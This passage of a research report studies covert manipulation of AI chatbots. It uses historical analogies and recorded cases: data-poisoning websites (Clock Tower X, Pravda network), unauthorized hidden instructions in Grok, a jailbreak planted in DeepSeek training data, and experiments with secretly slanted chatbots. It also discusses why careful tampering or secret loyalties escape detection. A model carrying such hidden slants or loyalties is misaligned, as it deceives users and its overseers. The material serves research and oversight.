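Shanor and colleagues' second study avoids the problem of extra lobbying by looking at a single kind of donation. When a chief executive gives personal money to a campaign, the campaign is supposed to record the donor's employer. The study found 17,314 such donations from the heads of firms in its sample. In about 13% of them, the record had no employer, or had the wrong job and employer. One campaign listed Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, as "Investor". Another listed the head of a $7 billion company as a "Race Car Owner".

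When a company's reputation was one standard deviation worse, the share of its chief executive's donations with an obscured employer was about 3 percentage points higher. Sloppy paperwork could explain much of the missing information, but it alone wouldn't explain why the problem was more common at companies with bad reputations.

Neither study measures dark money directly, but two leaks allowed a rough check. They revealed companies that had secretly given to the American Legislative Exchange Council (in 2011) and donors to the Republican Governors Association (in 2014). The Council's exposed donors had traceability scores 50% lower than those of other public companies, and the Association's scored 32% lower. These are simple comparisons of averages, and bigger companies may both lobby more and give more in secret. Still, the firms that gave secretly also relied on lobbying, which suggests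 that they added dark money to a large conventional effort.

Shanor and colleagues conclude from this that a disreputable firm's open influence is limited, because every open donation needs a politician willing to accept it. They add that stricter disclosure would therefore keep some corporate money out of politics altogether. Tampering with a model doesn't require a willing politician. A chemical company that no senator wants to be associated with would still need an accomplice at an AI developer, but the accomplice would never have to appear in public with it. The companies most tempted to tamper may therefore be rich ones that have recently become disreputable, such as BP in the summer of 2010, rather than the ones with the best connections.

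### Advertising as disguised lobbying

Influence can be in plain view and still have a hidden purpose. *Lobbying in Disguise* (Carattini, Matter and Roesti, 2026) studied advertising by American corporations with an interest in slowing climate action, such as the big oil companies. These companies spent more on advertising during election periods. Their spending also led the media to cover climate change and climate policy less, and with a more sceptical slant. A reader who sees one of these advertisements can't tell whether it affected the articles around it.

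Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because oil companies may prefer to advertise in outlets that are already sceptical. But the mechanism is plausible and doesn't require a conspiracy. An editor who knows which advertiser pays for the politics desk may soften a headline without being asked. Unlike bribing an insider, this involves no agreement that could leak and no hold-up problem. An advertiser that is unhappy with the coverage can stop buying advertisements.

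A developer with a few very large customers could come under the same pressure. If its staff deliberately and secretly trained a chatbot to soften its criticism of a major client, that would be covert manipulation even if the client never asked for it. An outsider would find it very hard to distinguish this from ordinary caution about defamation.

### Secret and open help in foreign elections

States have interfered in each other's national elections, openly and secretly, for as long as such elections have existed. In 1796 France openly tried to prevent George Washington's re-election and then, once he had decided to retire, the election of John Adams. A year later Britain secretly intervened in a French election, hoping for a parliament more willing to end the Revolution. Levin (2014) describes both cases in *‘George Washington Must Go’* as background to the first systematic data on election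 interference.

Levin (2016), in *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers*, counted cases in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) deliberately helped or hurt one side in another country's election at a significant actual or potential cost, which excluded kind words and photographs with a candidate. He found 117 interventions between 1946 and 2000, 81 of them American, affecting about one in nine of the period's 937 competitive national elections. About 64% were covert, meaning that ordinary voters did not know before election day that a foreign power was trying to help one side.

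The secret operations of these two countries can be counted because an unusual amount about them has become public. The KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin spent twelve years summarising secret files and then smuggled the summaries to the West, and congressional committees forced many CIA operations into the open. Levin ended the count at 2000 to give the evidence time to surface. Some secret interventions are no doubt still missing, so the true covert share is probably higher.

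In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote*, Levin then estimated how much the interventions changed vote shares. Levin predicted the governing party's share from its previous result, economic growth, the number of parties and similar factors, and measured how far the result moved when a foreign power helped the government or the opposition. On average, help shifted the result by about 3 percentage points in favor of the side that received it. The study estimated the effects of open and secret help separately, using two standard models of how the economy affects votes, and repeated both on a smaller set of elections matched for similar conditions.

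| Elections compared | Open help (points of vote share) | Secret help (points of vote share) |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, 698 elections | +5.4 | +2.3 |
| Alternative model, 700 elections | +5.5 | +2.6 |
| Main model, 139 matched elections | +5.3 | +3.2 |
| Alternative model, 139 matched elections | +6.9 | +2.8 |

The estimate for open help is larger than the one for secret help each time. In the main model, the estimate for secret help is not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the other three estimates in the table are. The standard errors in that model are 2.3 points for open help and 1.4 for secret help. If the two errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so a gap of 3 points could easily arise by chance.

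Levin's reasons for expecting a gap are still convincing. An intervener that wants to be able to deny its involvement has to keep its help small, and may give too little to win. Threats and promises also work only if voters hear them. In 2000 the United States publicly promised to lift sanctions on Yugoslavia if Slobodan Milosevic lost power. Levin's *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* estimates that without American help the opposition candidate, Vojislav Kostunica, would have led the first round by only about 46.5% to 43.4%, instead of winning outright with 51.7%.

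But interveners usually work closely with the party they are helping, which tells them what its voters will tolerate. Before the 1969 Thai election, the party the United States was funding insisted on complete secrecy, claiming that "A leak would destroy them". In West Germany in 1953, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer pressed the Americans for open support, although some American officials feared a backlash. Interveners therefore help openly where voters will welcome it and secretly where they won't. If the Americans had openly backed the Thai party, it might have done much worse than 2 points.

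Ten interventions combined open and secret help, and the main model links them to a loss of about 10 points. Levin suspects that only desperate candidates got both kinds of help. Boris Yeltsin was one of them. He had 8% in the polls before American help began in 1996, but unlike most of the others, he won.

Secret tampering with a chatbot would share some of these limits. A government can't use it to deliver a threat, and a stronger slant is easier to notice, so the manipulator also has to limit its size to keep it secret. But secretly funding a party in ten provinces takes more cash and couriers than funding it in one, whereas a change to a model reaches every user for the same cost. The manipulator would still need to know which answers to change. In the Ralph Bunche Institute's interview *Inside Jobs*, Levin argues that AI won't make meddling more frequent by making fake news cheaper to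 produce, because the hard part is knowing which stories change votes, and foreign powers get that knowledge from the local politicians they help.

### Open endorsements since 2025

The United States has recently backed foreign politicians openly. Before Argentina's legislative elections in October 2025, President Trump threatened to deny the country a $20 billion aid package if President Javier Milei's party lost. The American government also bought about $1.5 billion worth of pesos, and Milei's party won. Trump also supported the right-wing candidate in Poland's presidential election. Later in the year, he backed a candidate in Honduras and threatened there would be "hell to pay" over alleged fraud.

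Levin told the Ralph Bunche Institute that the method was ordinary, so this may not be a move away from secrecy. Interveners have used explicit threats or promises in more than 30% of cases since the end of the Cold War. In 2009, for example, Barack Obama's administration threatened to cut off aid to Lebanon if Hezbollah won the election. Levin found the Argentine case unusual for the amount of money at risk and the choice to help such an ideologically extreme politician.

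It is also too early to measure any shift. Secret interventions from 2025 and 2026 will take years to become public, and until they do, open ones will seem to dominate, as they would have in a count made in any earlier year. Even the updated dataset in *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin, 2025) ends in 2014. It contains 37.4% more cases than the original and shows no change in the effects of interventions after the Cold War.

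The Argentine case is more useful as an example of an actor with little to gain from secrecy. Trump was not embarrassed to be seen pressuring Argentine voters, and no covert programme could have offered them $20 billion. A government in that position has little reason to secretly slant a chatbot when a public statement will do more.

### Secret and open attempts to overthrow governments

In *Covert Regime Change*, the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke compiles similar data on a more drastic kind of influence, American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989 (reviewed in Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021, *Roundtable 13-3*). Sixty-four were covert and six were open. A US-backed government took power in 25 of the covert cases, or 39%, compared with 66% of the open ones.

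Six open cases are far too few to show that secrecy makes such attempts fail. Four successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%. If two of those four attempts had failed, the open success rate would have been 33%, below the covert one.

Covert and open operations also had different targets. O'Rourke classes operations as offensive if they aimed to replace an already hostile government, typically a communist one under Soviet protection. The first eighteen of these, all covert, failed. Open attacks on the same governments would have risked war with a nuclear power, so the near-hopeless cases were left to covert action. Without those eighteen, the covert success rate is 25 out of 46, or 54%, which is much closer to the open rate, though this overcorrects somewhat because it removes only failures. Operations to prevent a future threat or to keep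 control of a weaker neighbour succeeded about half the time.

O'Rourke argues that governments prefer secrecy because it lowers the cost of an attempt dramatically and the chance of success only moderately. Suppose a covert attempt costs 1 unit and succeeds 39% of the time, while an open one costs 10 and succeeds 66% of the time. If a friendly government is worth 20 units, the covert attempt yields 6.8 on average (0.39 × 20 − 1) and the open one 3.2. The open attempt yields more once a friendly government is worth over about 33 units. At 50, for example, it yields 23 and the covert one 18.5. This fits O'Rourke's claim that governments accept the cost of acting openly when success matters most to them.

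The same arithmetic could make tampering with a model attractive even if it usually failed, because an attempt may cost the head of an AI developer, who already has access, very little. But Levin found that once a government had decided to interfere in an election, differences in cost between open and secret methods had no significant influence on which it chose. The choice depended on how it expected voters to react.

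Failed covert operations also harmed the United States more than it seemed at the time. Governments that survived an American attempt to remove them were considerably more likely to get into a militarised dispute with the United States afterwards. Even successful operations achieved less than planners hoped, since the new governments were no less likely to enter such disputes than governments the United States had left alone.

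### Why governments choose secrecy when it often fails

Low cost is only a partial explanation. Jenna Jordan, one of the reviewers, asks why policymakers would accept even a low cost when success is unlikely. Several other explanations lead to different predictions about who would tamper with an AI model.

Deniability is the most familiar reason for hiding influence. Joshua Rovner suggests that leaders may knowingly gamble on long shots if they can disclaim responsibility for a disaster. But O'Rourke accepts that the Soviet Union had spies everywhere and often knew who was behind an operation, so deniability must have been aimed mainly at other audiences, such as voters at home and neutral governments. A tampered model would offer more deniability than a coup, since a developer can always blame the model's behavior on its training.

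Secrecy can also help to avoid escalation, even if the rival knows who is responsible. A government that learns privately of an operation against its ally can choose to say nothing, while one that suffers a public attack may feel that it has to respond. On this view, both sides have an interest in keeping the matter quiet. This explanation fits the offensive operations against Soviet allies well, but not those against weak countries that couldn't have hit back. Ryan Grauer, another of the reviewers, points out that a covert operation that failed or became public could carry many of the same risks as an open one. A state tampering with a rival's AI models might count on similar restraint, since the victim may rather fix the model quietly than admit that its officials had relied on it for months.

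A third possibility is that governments hide their actions to avoid being accused of breaking international law. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force against another state's political independence, so a government that openly overthrows another has to find a legal excuse or admit that it ignores rules it wants others to obey. This would explain why the United States, which often invoked liberal principles, used secret methods so often. It explains election meddling less well, because governments threaten foreign voters openly, and Levin found that legal issues were not the main concern in how interveners used campaign money.

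A final factor is loss aversion, the tendency to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain of the same size. The United States began fifteen offensive covert operations in 1949 and 1950. Thirteen had failed by 1956, yet it began three more between 1958 and 1961, again by supporting dissidents. Grauer finds this hard to explain as rational calculation. It is easier to understand if American leaders saw each communist government as a loss they might still reverse. Loss aversion doesn't by itself explain secrecy, because a desperate leader could gamble in public too. But a hidden failure is easier to bear than a public one, so leaders who feel they are losing may secretly attempt things with little chance of success that they would never attempt openly. A company that expects to lose its main market to a new law could reason the same way and pay to tamper with a model, even if it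 would have dismissed the plan as too unlikely to work when business was good.

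## Recorded attempts to shape what AI models say

Governments, advertising firms and at least one employee of an AI company have already tried to change what chatbots say about politics. Some announced their attempts, and others had to report theirs in filings. The remaining attempts were discovered mainly because they were conspicuous, so they are a poor guide to what a careful actor could do.

### Rules that anyone can read

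In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), that allows federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers follow two principles. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. They must also be neutral and not slant answers towards "ideological dogmas". The only dogma the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion, and the problems it cites include an image generator that changed the race or sex of Vikings and Founding Fathers.

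The neutrality principle has a large exception. A developer may not deliberately build in a partisan judgment unless the user asks for it or can easily find out about it. The order also instructed the White House budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's standing instructions or specifications. A slant that would breach the principle if undocumented may therefore be acceptable if the developer documents it. The order thus comes close to distinguishing disclosed shaping from covert manipulation, although it covers only government purchases.

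*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the budget director's memo from that December (Vought, 2025), filled in the details. It requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guides for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for more, such as the standing instructions. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own version in May. A vendor that won't correct a breach can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. National security systems are exempt, and the memo expires after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise.

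Hickok (2026) objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to only weak scrutiny. That also makes it hard to tell whether the order has changed any model's answers. A developer that had quietly changed its chatbot to please the White House would have no reason to disclose it. The memo's optional questions cover changes made to comply with other governments' regulations, but not changes made for the American government. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman think firms might make such changes without being asked, because the executive branch controls contracts, export licences for chips and antitrust cases. They give no example involving an AI model.

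China's rules apply to any generative AI service offered to the Chinese public. Since August 2023, providers have had to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that incites subversion of the state. A 2024 technical standard sets limits on how often chatbots may answer or refuse certain questions. A developer writes one list of questions that its chatbot should refuse and another that it should answer, and the second includes questions about China's political system and history. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the first list and no more than 5% of the second, so a company can't comply by making it refuse all political questions.

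In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The testers work for a rival government, and a test built around Chinese narratives can't detect slants in American models. It also can't isolate the effect of China's rules requiring models to respect socialist values, since DeepSeek's models presumably learned from an already censored Chinese internet. The rules are public, but how they are applied is much less so. A user in Brazil can look them up and still not know which sentence in an answer about Taiwan is there because of them.

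OpenAI's Model Spec is a company's public attempt to shape what its models say. Anyone could compare the October 2026 revision with the old text, so there was nothing to leak. But the published text doesn't show who asked for the changes. It is also harder to check whether a model follows broad values, such as the five in the revision, than whether it follows specific rules. An outsider can test whether a chatbot sets out the main positions on abortion, but people might never agree on whether it showed enough care.

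### Israel's registered contractors

Israel's arrangement with the American firm Clock Tower X is unusually well documented because American law required the firm to disclose it. Anyone who does political work in the United States for a foreign government generally has to register with the Justice Department and file the contract. Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Trump, registered Clock Tower X on 18 September 2025. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025), published on 6 October, reported that the contract was worth $6 million through the end of the year. The formal client was the German branch of the French advertising group Havas, which was working for Israel.

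Most of the contract was ordinary publicity. At least 80% of the content had to suit young audiences on TikTok, podcasts and similar outlets, and the target was 50 million impressions a month. But the contract also promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to Responsible Statecraft. GPT is the family of models behind ChatGPT. The promise seems to mean that the firm would publish pages in the hope that chatbots would adopt their framing.

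Clock Tower X has published websites under at least nine brands, according to Poulson in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*. One of them, Allyvia.org, promotes the military relationship between the United States and Israel. In February 2026 the firm filed a copy of a favourable Allyvia article about an American-owned nuclear facility in Israel, with a notice at the bottom that the firm distributes it on behalf of the State of Israel. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* found such notices on all the firm's sites, although at first glance the sites appear to belong to independent organisations. Most of them get only a few hundred visitors a month, according to Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026).

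The disclosure is at the bottom of the page, and a chatbot that uses the page can omit it. Drop Site asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether it would benefit the United States to enhance military cooperation with Israel. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. Clock Tower X had told the Justice Department what it was doing, but someone who read Perplexity's answer would have to open the page and read to the end to learn who had paid for it.

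The contract kept growing after it was publicized. Poulson reported that a filing on 26 December raised it to $9 million. Clock Tower X's June 2026 filing lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million from April to October, or $31.5 million in all, and Drop Site puts the contract's total at $46.5 million. That total should not be treated as the price of influencing chatbots, because the June filing labels every payment "Digital Advertising" and describes a nationwide campaign against antisemitism, with no mention of AI. The filing reached the Justice Department on 7 June, more than two months after the start of the period it covers. The department's index of the firm's paperwork shows 16 batches of publicity material for July 2026 alone.

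It isn't clear how well any of this worked. Parscale's team told Axios that it was "seeing success" but declined to provide data. Drop Site showed its analysis of chatbot answers and training data to disinformation experts, who thought the campaign was working. But a citation proves only that a chatbot found a page, and the chatbot might have given the same answer without that page.

In the summer of 2026 Israel was paying for similar work through another firm, the advertising company Piro, which ran a think tank called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. *Politico* was the first to notice the institute. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* counted more than 100 articles in under a month, written by AI and apparently aimed at chatbots. Piro had also registered, but the filing quoted in Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From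 Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* says the purpose was to "educate the U.S. public" about Israel, so the interest in chatbots is the reporters' inference. Clock Tower X's original contract had stated that interest explicitly, and the press reported it widely. Firms may since have learned to describe such work as vaguely as Facebook's lobbyists described their "spectrum issues".

### The Pravda websites

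The Pravda network consists of websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a multilingual model, recounts that VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. The agency had found more than 190 sites, which nobody had declared as an attempt to influence AI.

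The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, far more than any human audience could want. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project warned that the articles appeared to be meant for chatbots, a practice now called "LLM grooming". In March NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) was the first to cover the finding, and the figure spread widely.

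*LLMs grooming or data voids*, a peer-reviewed study, disputes the claim that Pravda sites have groomed chatbots to repeat falsehoods. On 22 April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate copies of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of those 34 warned that the claim was unverified or disputed, and only four used the site to back a false claim.

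Those 34 citations came almost entirely from very narrow questions. NewsGuard had written the questions behind 14 of them, and the researchers had written the rest to match obscure Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. Questions about claims that major news outlets had widely debunked produced hardly any citations. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a chatbot uses whatever it finds. They also criticise NewsGuard for not releasing its full set of questions, for wording some of them to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

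The 5% figure is also weak because the 416 answers came from only 13 questions, each asked 32 times. A different set of 13 questions could have changed the result a lot.

More importantly, targeting and thin coverage can occur together. The researchers reasoned that successful grooming would produce citations across all kinds of questions. But a sensible actor would concentrate on subjects where it had little competition, and the result would look just like a data void. The researchers accept that someone can create a void artificially. Their study gives good reason to think that, by the spring of 2025, the network had not changed answers on well-covered subjects, but it doesn't show what the people running the network wanted.

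Other groups have since run larger audits. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. The British think tank Demos asked AI models about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda body set up by the late Yevgeny Prigozhin and now under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports the Demos results in Ukrainian.

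| Audit | What the questions were about | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | About 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids*, April 2025 | Well-known and obscure Pravda claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned Russian body | About 17% |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Subjects with hardly any mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% (two models) |

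The highest rate is for the subjects with the least coverage, as the data-void explanation predicts. I wouldn't compare the other figures too closely, because the audits used different models and definitions. For example, the Global Disinformation Index counted contested claims as well as false ones.

A NATO research centre tried to detect targeting from the timing of AI assistants' citations. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share didn't rise as the election approached, as one would expect it to if somebody had been pushing to influence the vote. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the differences came mainly from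 how the assistants find their sources. However, a campaign that had been running at a constant level for years would also show no rise. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found that almost a fifth of the chatbot answers in its own investigation cited Russian state-attributed sources. It concluded that limited access to data makes it impossible to say whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

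Much of this evidence is about pages that a chatbot looks up while answering, which a developer can block. Text absorbed in training is much harder to remove. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab, checked Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still tiny compared with the roughly two billion pages in each monthly release.

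DFRLab thinks this will almost certainly skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It couldn't test this, because the large open model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1, was trained only on text up to December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. In tests on older material, the model completed a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine almost word for word. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, even though the archive contained nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. Developers filter what they take from the archive, so a page in it may never reach a model.

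Better evidence of Russian intent emerged in June 2026, but it concerns a different organisation. Bloomberg obtained 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm already under American, British and EU sanctions. The documents, as summarised in InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), describe plans for networks of websites that would influence search engines and chatbots. One plan was for a Wikipedia-style site carrying misleading material about Armenian politicians, and another was for about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. At least three of the Wikipedia-style sites went up before a hosting company blocked them. So people working for the Kremlin wanted to influence chatbots, but whether the owners of the Pravda sites wanted the same is still a guess. Contractors also have reasons to promise more than they can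 deliver, and *LLMs grooming or data voids* notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

Exposure hasn't stopped the Pravda network, and DFRLab reports that its output has increased. But developers now know which sites to exclude. The network's sites are under EU sanctions, and TildeOpen's developers filtered them out of its training data. Such exclusion may be the main way exposure hurts an actor with little reputation left to lose.

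### Grok and its owner

The recorded cases closest to secret tampering by an insider come from xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the chatbot Grok. In February 2025, within a week of Grok 3's release, users who asked it about misinformation saw in its displayed reasoning that it had a standing instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee who had recently come from OpenAI had added the instruction without asking anyone. The company removed it.

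On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about baseball or software. The next day xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 in the morning, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person, but promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

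The February instruction protected Musk's reputation, and the May one pushed a subject he had often posted about. This looks suspicious, but no public evidence shows that Musk ordered either change. An employee might have hoped to please him or shared his opinions. But a company that had done this on purpose would also blame a junior employee. Even if xAI's account of February is right, the instruction was covert manipulation with Musk as the principal, since the definition doesn't require the principal to know about it.

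Both changes were crude. They relied on standing instructions, which are ordinary sentences that a chatbot may repeat to its users. Training Grok to protect Musk's reputation would have left no such sentence behind. The May change also affected answers that Grok posted in public, where thousands of people could compare them.

The third episode may not have been tampering. Within days of Grok 4's release in July 2025, users discovered that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering questions on controversial subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. Nobody found an instruction telling it to do so. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that because xAI had built it, it should find out what the company or Musk had said. The company said it had not intended this behavior and rewrote the model's instructions.

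xAI's explanation is plausible, and if it's true, the behaviour was an honest error. But a model with a secret loyalty to its owner might do the same thing, and outsiders couldn't check the explanation because they couldn't inspect how xAI had trained the model. They could see the searches only because Grok displayed them, and Grok would not have needed to search if it had learned Musk's opinions in training.

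None of this appears to have hurt xAI much with the Pentagon, its largest potential customer. In the same month as the Grok 4 episode, the Pentagon chose xAI as one of four AI developers for agreements worth up to $200 million each, according to Dillingham and colleagues. Other customers may have been put off without saying so.

### What the record leaves out

Journalists, users and researchers found these cases through official filings, huge numbers of web pages, and obviously strange answers or instructions. As far as anyone has reported, no auditor found one by examining a model's internals. Carefully trained biases on narrow subjects would leave none of those traces, so they would probably be missing from the record even if they were common.

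The known cases of tampering provide almost no evidence about how many careful cases there are. Suppose that insiders make 20 crude changes, like the one to Grok in May, and 20 careful ones. If outsiders discover 90% of the crude changes and 5% of the careful ones, the record will contain 18 crude cases and one careful one. A reader would conclude that insiders are careless and that tampering is nearly always discovered, although 21 of the 40 changes are still hidden. If insiders had made no careful changes, the record would still contain the 18 crude cases, and only the one careful case would be missing.

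Time may bring a few more cases to light, as it did with secret election interventions, but people have been using chatbots in large numbers only since the end of 2022. Some cases also become known because the person responsible discloses them, which an intelligence service would not do. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher who in 2025 planted text in the training data of DeepSeek's R1 model that let users get around its safeguards, and who then co-wrote an account of it.

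Where people look and what the law requires contractors to disclose also skew the record. Israel is so prominent partly because its contractors had to register in the United States. A government that hired the same firms to influence chatbots in a country without such a register might never appear. The audits of Pravda tested chatbots on Russian claims, so they could hardly have shown that a chatbot favoured a Gulf monarchy or a mining company.

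Some changes that look like tampering will turn out to have other causes. On 14 August 2026, the share of ChatGPT's citations that went to the discussion site Reddit suddenly fell below 1%, and Lawfare reports that nobody outside OpenAI knows for sure why. An earlier fall, in September 2025, cut Reddit's share price by more than 10%. One popular explanation for that fall was an obscure change to Google Search, but a hidden favour to one of Reddit's competitors could have caused the same drop in citations.

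Biases that favour the American government are especially likely to be missing from the record. Dillingham and colleagues point out that every institution now able to evaluate the leading models belongs to the executive branch, that their evaluations are classified, and that no independent body checks for such biases. If an American official had persuaded a developer to slant a model, the people best placed to discover it would work for the same government and couldn't publish what they found.

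## How much influence a manipulated model can deliver

Secretly tampering with a model is worth the risk only if it changes something the actor cares about. The recorded cases offer little evidence of this, since nobody measured their effect on people's opinions or decisions. But several groups of researchers have built slanted chatbots and tested them on volunteers.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

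In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closest to testing what happens when a developer quietly slants its own product. They built a chatbot with the usual features, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks.

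In one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. People in one of these groups also had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

The covert arguments moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 95% range for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect could be zero. An index combining three questions did show a small covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

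The result was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the slanted chatbot had heard it mention basic income. Velez and colleagues then put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and suggested conversations about money on the home page, but 40% still never encountered the argument.

The argument also had little effect on the people who heard it, moving them by about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation contained only 54 words in sentences that named the policy, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to argue moved no further than the rest.

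Some features of the test favoured the manipulator. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Other features worked against the manipulator. The chatbot followed a standing instruction that allowed one mention per relevant session, whereas a developer could train a model to be more persuasive. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information.

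A side test suggests that a manipulated chatbot's influence depends heavily on whether the subject comes up. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to present social media favourably to some and even-handedly to others. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight weeks on basic income, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

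### Persuasion people recognise and slants they miss

AI is very good at open persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 text conversations in which an AI model or a human tried to change people's minds, mostly about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It was also more than three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

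AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A covert manipulator can hardly use this advantage, because a chatbot that argued at length for a new tax when asked about household budgets would obviously be campaigning.

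Recognising persuasion doesn't protect people much, however. Participants in Velez and colleagues' study clearly saw that the openly persuasive chatbot was trying to change their minds, but their views still shifted. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT corrected 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economic policy. A warning that the model was biased against the person's own party reduced the effect by only 28%, though it also made people less willing to use AI. A manipulator therefore hides a slant mainly to avoid the consequences of exposure, and hiding it may weaken the effect.

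An experiment with shoppers measured that sacrifice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue after secretly marking a fifth of its titles as sponsored. People using an ordinary search page that ranked these titles higher chose one 22.4% of the time, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. People using a chatbot that promoted the sponsored titles chose one 61.2% of the time, but this fell to 40.7% when the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing. Concealment thus removed about half of the chatbot's influence, measured from the 20% baseline. The remaining influence was still large, and only 14.6% of the shoppers whose chatbot was told to hide its promotion reported noticing any bias.

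Slanted writing assistants can also change people's opinions without their noticing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one answer affected both what they wrote and their answers to a later survey. In March 2026, some of the same researchers published a larger test with over 2,500 people, covering subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, biased suggestions moved people almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, including people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called it reasonable and balanced.

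That is about as far as Velez and colleagues' open conversation moved people (0.49 points on a five-point scale) and nearly ten times as far as their covert chatbot did (0.05 points). The comparison is rough, since the subjects differed and people writing an essay had already spent several minutes thinking about the question. But the writing assistants probably did so well because everyone using them was already writing about the death penalty, so nobody had to bring it up first. A hidden slant seems to work best on people who have raised the subject themselves.

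### What one point could do in a close election

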